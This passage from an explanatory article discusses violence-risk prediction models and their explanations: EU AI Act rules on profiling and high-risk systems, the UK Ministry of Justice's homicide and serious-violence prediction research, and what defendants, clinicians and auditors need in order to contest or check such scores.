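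Models that include facts people can change, such as drug treatment or employment, give a person more to act on. But a counterfactual explanation describes what would lower the score, which may not make the person less likely to be violent. Suppose a model gives lower scores to men who attend a drug programme, because in the past the men who volunteered for it were already less dangerous. A man who enrols after reading his explanation will lower his score, but he may be just as dangerous as before.

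### Which European rules apply now

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data. The ban has applied since February 2025. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

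Whether the ban applies depends largely on the word "solely". It would cover police who predict that a man will offend using only a score calculated from his debts, address and personality. A tool that probation staff combine with other evidence about a convicted person would more likely count as high-risk, which is legal but regulated. The example network is harder to classify because one of its inputs is an arrest. Arrests are personal data too, so relying on the network's score alone could still count as profiling.

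The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, if the assessment isn't based solely on profiling. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, test their accuracy, make human oversight possible and give users enough information to interpret the output. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list.

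Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Unlike the GDPR right, this right covers decisions that a human makes using a score. But it may reveal less about the model, because a judge could explain how much weight the score received without explaining why it was high.

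It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was also due to apply from August 2026 and is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. Someone scored in October 2026 can invoke the ban, but can't count on an Article 86 explanation before December 2027.

### The British homicide-prediction research

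The AI Act does not bind the British government, whose Ministry of Justice has studied how to predict who will kill. The public learned about this research mainly through freedom-of-information requests by Statewatch, a civil-liberties group. The ministry said the Homicide Prediction Project would review characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide and test how well that risk could be assessed from police and government data (Euronews, 2025).

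Statewatch and the Ministry of Justice describe the inputs differently. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry expected "health markers", such as those for mental health, addiction and self-harm, to be strong predictors. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *UK is going full Minority Report with 'murder prediction' research*, it later said the project used existing data on convicted offenders. Both accounts could be partly right if the police supplied a large database and the ministry made predictions only for the convicted people in it. A convicted man's data could then include times when he was a victim.

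The project's intended use is also disputed. Statewatch found references to "future operationalisation" in the documents. In November 2023, the Ministry of Justice said in reply to one of the requests that it had no plans to share the pilot's predictions with police forces for operational use. That reply does not rule out probation officers using a later version.

In December 2025 the ministry published *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). It appears to be the project's final report, since its aims and one of its police forces match the project's. The study covered 274,811 people with at least one conviction and used more than 1,500 variables from six data sources. It compared three types of model and recommended considering Explainable Boosting Machines, which are readable and are not neural networks, for future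 risk assessments. The versions whose accuracy the report summarises used 40 variables, which is still too many for the concise explanation the European court had in mind.

The researchers found no evidence that local police data significantly improved the predictions. But this data covered only 8.7 per cent of the people, or about 24,000. If serious violence was as common among them as in the whole group, only about 1,000 went on to commit it. The result is weak evidence that such data is useless, though it gives the ministry little reason to collect it.

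Serious violence was rare even in this group, at 4.5 per cent of men and 1.9 per cent of women. If a model correctly identified a group of men with three times the average male risk, about 86 in 100 of them would not commit serious violence. A man told he is "high risk" needs that figure as well as the reasons for his score.

Setchi and colleagues describe their work as research with no immediate effect on decisions about anyone, but the ministry already uses other scores. It currently predicts serious non-sexual violence with a logistic regression in OASys, the prison and probation assessment system. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that prisoners have complained that they can't challenge false information in OASys. Even a perfect explanation of the formula would be of little use to them unless they could also correct their records.

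### What a defendant, a clinician and an auditor need

| | A post hoc explanation can help to show | Other evidence must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendant | Whether correcting an entry would change the score | Whether the entry is wrong, and whether the score is accurate for people like him |
| Clinician | Whether the score reflects an old entry or something she already knows | What would make the patient less likely to be violent |
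| Auditor | Which inputs or cases to examine first | Whether the model works, and for whom |

A defendant needs an explanation that is correct for his own case and specific enough to contest. Rerunning the model with a corrected record does this better than a list of attributions, which can understate the effect of a correction. But it works only if the agency lets him or his lawyer choose which entries to change. If he objects to the model itself, for example because nobody has tested it on people in his state, answering the objection requires validation studies.

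A clinician usually wants to know what to do next. It may be true that a patient's score would be low if the notes did not mention the seclusion room, but she can use this counterfactual only to check whether the note is recent. To learn whether a quieter room or a change of medication prevents assaults, she needs trials of those measures.

An auditor needs post hoc explanations least, because someone with full access can run the model on any case and compare its predictions with what happened. Attributions may suggest where to look, but the auditor needs outcomes, error counts for each group, the code and a list of the inputs.

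Organisations don't always keep records of their models. The German blog post *Predictive Policing* summarises an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates into at least 23 models built by Avon and Somerset Police in England. Auditors from the firm Eticas could find neither the source code nor the list of variables. The force had stopped using its models of child exploitation in 2023 as unfit for use, and there was no record of why.
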